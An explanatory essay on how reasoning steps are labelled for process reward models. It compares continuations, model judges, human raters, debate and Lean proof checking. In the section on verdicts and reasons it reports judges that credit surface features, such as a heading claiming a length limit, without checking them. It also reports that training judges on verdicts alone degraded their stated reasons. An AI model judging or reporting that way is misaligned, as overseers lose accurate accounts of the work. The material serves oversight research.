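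Generating the continuations also takes a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with eight continuations each requires 128 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method that needs fewer, because it uses binary search to find the first wrong step. The search starts at step 8. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the later steps, and otherwise it moves to the first half. Four such tests locate the error with 32 continuations. But the search assumes that no continuation can recover from an error. If step 3 is wrong and one continuation from step 8 still reaches the correct answer, the search looks for the error in steps 9 to 16. *SCAN* (2025) still treats noise and the amount of computation as the method's two main problems.

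Scores of this kind also need a different rule for judging whole solutions. Suppose the four steps of a sound solution score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, rising as the model gets closer to the answer. Multiplying them gives 0.24, although the model is certain to succeed by the last step. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last score, which makes the process reward model work much like an outcome reward model.

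### Continuations, model judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues compared PRM800K's human labels with automatic labels derived from continuations. They also tried a third source, a larger Qwen model that judged each step of the same solutions. The table gives the three resulting reward models' scores for locating the first wrong step in the *ProcessBench* collections, on the same combined scale as before.

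| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuations gave the best labels for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where a model that starts from a sound step seldom fails. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuation labels rejected nearly half of the sound solutions and still located only 12.1% of the errors. Human labels did best on everything harder than GSM8K, even though OpenAI's raters had labelled only MATH problems.

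The gap is widest for solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. *ProcessBench* has 259 of these from Omni-MATH. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Continuation labels come from final answers, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on them learns little about errors that leave the answer correct.

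Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. This filter discarded about 60% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining labels averaged 73.5 on the table's scale and located 56.0% of the errors in the 259 solutions, twice as many as the model trained on human labels. Nobody labelled steps by hand to train it, but people still supplied the answer keys, and experts supplied the *ProcessBench* verdicts used to confirm that the method worked.

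The comparison doesn't show that automatic labels are better than human ones in general. OpenAI's raters had labelled solutions by an early GPT-4, which probably made different mistakes from the newer models in the test. The model judge in the table was also weak by later standards. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, averaged 87.9 when simply asked to find the first wrong step. *StepWiser* (2025) calls human step labels "generally infeasible" for larger and harder datasets. For school and competition mathematics, human labels may now be needed only for testing.

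### Where model judges agree

A model judge can also label steps when continuations would be a poor guide. In *PRO-Step* (2026), Kim, Lee and Kim studied a model that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model might reach the right answer even though its search returned the wrong article, so they wanted labels that depended on the evidence. They had QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, mark 109,664 steps as good or bad. They told it to mark a step bad by default, and good only if the step made a verifiable contribution. A claim that did not appear in the retrieved documents counted as invented, even if it was true. A new search after a failed one could be good, so labelling did not stop at the first error.

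To check the labels, Kim and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge 500 steps by the same rules.

| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

These figures compare one model with another, so they would be just as high if both models made the same mistakes. The researchers also labelled 50 complete attempts themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. If they labelled 64% of the steps good, as QwQ-32B did, chance agreement would be 54% and kappa about 0.65. Both figures combine all kinds of step, and few of the steps consisted of reasoning alone.

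Agreement on answers was high partly because QwQ-32B's instructions included the correct answer. For reasoning steps, the models had to decide whether a passage added something new and useful, and they agreed on only 28 of 50. Kim and colleagues say this is because the question is subjective, and they point out that such steps made up just 0.5% of their training data. That is a fair defence for a search agent, but nearly every step in a legal or philosophical argument is of this kind.

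The labels helped the agent somewhat, raising the average share of exactly correct answers from 32.7% to 34.5%. Reward models built for other purposes did worse when they had more attempts to choose from, because they gave high scores to coherent reasoning about facts that no document supported.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many model judges now write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check whether those reasons match people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compared two replies and explained their choice in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers inspected 93 of the results by hand. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared among them. Each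 reason could match only one point, so a vague reason could not earn credit several times.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred reply B. They noted four problems: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the four problems, but o3-mini's covered none. Instead, o3-mini credited B for its emojis, its clearly labelled options and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either reply.

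Over the whole collection, the best of 19 judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. A judge can have a good reason that the expert didn't write down, so missing the other 60% doesn't show that the judge's reasoning was faulty. A second expert would presumably miss some of the first one's points too. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing comparisons and discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the 40%, since both were scored against the same list of points and chose the preferred reply about equally often.

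Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write their own criteria, compare the two replies on each one and then pick a winner. They measured the results against HelpSteer3's human explanations, which a language model had arranged into criteria.

| Judge | Right final verdict | Match with human criteria | Right verdict on matched criteria |
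|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Rewarded for the final verdict only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Rewarded for criteria as well | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

After training, the judge in the second row picked winners slightly more often, but its stated reasons got worse. A developer who looked only at the first column would have called the training a success. Evaluating the judge only by its picks repeats the problem of outcome supervision in the model that is supposed to supervise reasoning.

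Chen and colleagues produced the third row by training a separate small model to compare two replies on one criterion at a time. This model was not given the judge's final verdict, so the judge could not earn this part of the reward by making every criterion favour its chosen winner. But the small model was trained on a larger model's evaluations, and people supplied only the overall preferences. The researchers used the human explanations to test the method.

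A related proposal, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is weakened by the same arrangement. It rewards a judge for citing the differences that should decide between two replies. A language model writes the reference list of differences, and the researchers keep the list if its quotations are genuine and the resulting verdict matches the human one. Humans verified only the winner, although the paper describes the evidence as human-verified. A list that reaches the right winner by emphasising the wrong difference would pass the filter.

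### Helping raters find mistakes

Developers can also give raters a model's criticism to check, because confirming an error is usually easier than finding it. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

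That work gets harder as errors become rarer. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty steps and 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 steps are faulty, it flags 400 faulty steps and 50 sound ones. If only 50 are faulty, it flags 40 faulty steps and 95 sound ones, so a rater who trusts it will reject more than twice as many sound steps as faulty ones. A rater who reads only the flagged steps will also miss the other ten faulty steps.

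People and models can still be more accurate together than either is alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people without it. But the form of the help matters. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and used its help more sensibly when they saw only the search results and evidence. Microsoft's raters of web agents had seen verdicts and reasons, which is the riskier arrangement.

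In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they had not read. Participants answered 60% correctly without help and 88% after a debate between models that had the story. Exposing the other's errors helped each debater win, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine.

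These judges could understand the text but didn't have access to it, so a genuine quotation could settle a dispute. Quotations can't settle the many arguments about law or policy that depend on how much weight to give to facts both sides accept. A debate also produces a verdict only on the answer. To produce step labels from it, someone would have to decide which objections were justified.

### Proofs that a computer can check

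In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid without a human rater. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program checks that every inference follows from the rules. The proof's style and the fame of its conclusion don't affect the result. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that a Lean version was ready a day after the models found the proof.

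People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean's whole numbers can't go below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a baker with 48 rolls takes orders for 60, a careless formalisation gives 0 rolls left over and hides the shortage of 12. Lean will accept a correct proof about these numbers, but a reader who expects ordinary subtraction will misunderstand what it proves. Checking the definitions in a statement about waves takes much more knowledge. But the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have less to check when Lean checks the proof.

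A developer could use Lean to label a model's ordinary written solution, but another model would first have to translate each step into Lean's formal language. If the translation silently repaired a gap, the faulty original would get a good label. Lean also doesn't measure progress or understanding. It accepts true but useless lines as well as the central idea, and it accepts a proof by thousands of separate cases that doesn't help mathematicians understand why the theorem holds. Most reasoning outside mathematics has no agreed axioms to check it against.

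### The people who still do the rating

These methods have not ended the demand for raters. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies. The instructions define an excellent reply as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors are also told to mark down sycophancy. Because they rate whole replies and are told to reward warmth, a reward model that favours a pleasant tone may have learned that preference as intended.

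Companies advertise their raters' expertise, but the work does not always use it. One rater interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checks AI-generated videos for clarity and visual errors. The job gives him enough stability to keep freelancing, but he said, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all". Another took a job training xAI's chatbot Grok after looking for entry-level media work for four to five months.

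The cost of careful labelling depends on how long each label takes and what the rater earns. A 16-minute label like those in *Hard2Verify* would cost about £3.50 at the roughly £13 an hour that Hosking's crowd workers earned, and people with graduate degrees in mathematics can expect to earn more. Raters who are paid by the task also have a reason to finish sooner.

Some raters use AI to save time. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs over it. One dismissed contractor said, "I just needed a little boost". Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

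Enforcing the ban takes human judgment too. Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. An internal document bars them from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and from revealing what made them suspicious. Some honest raters work fast or write repetitively, so reviewers will sometimes wrongly suspect them.

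Banning raters from using chatbots makes sense even when developers openly use models as judges. A developer who labels data with a model knows where the labels came from and can test them against human ones. But if raters secretly get their labels from a chatbot, that test compares one model with another.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. A few such raters do limited damage. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two replies 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall figure falls to 77%, and if that rater always picks the reply that seems worse, it falls to 74%. Under the reward model's formula, the better reply still leads in the second case, though its lead shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

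Copying a chatbot's verdicts is harder to correct for than choosing at random, which favours no particular kind of reply. Raters who copy the same chatbot all reproduce its preferences, and the reward model can learn them. Test questions with gold labels won't expose these raters if the chatbot gets those questions right.
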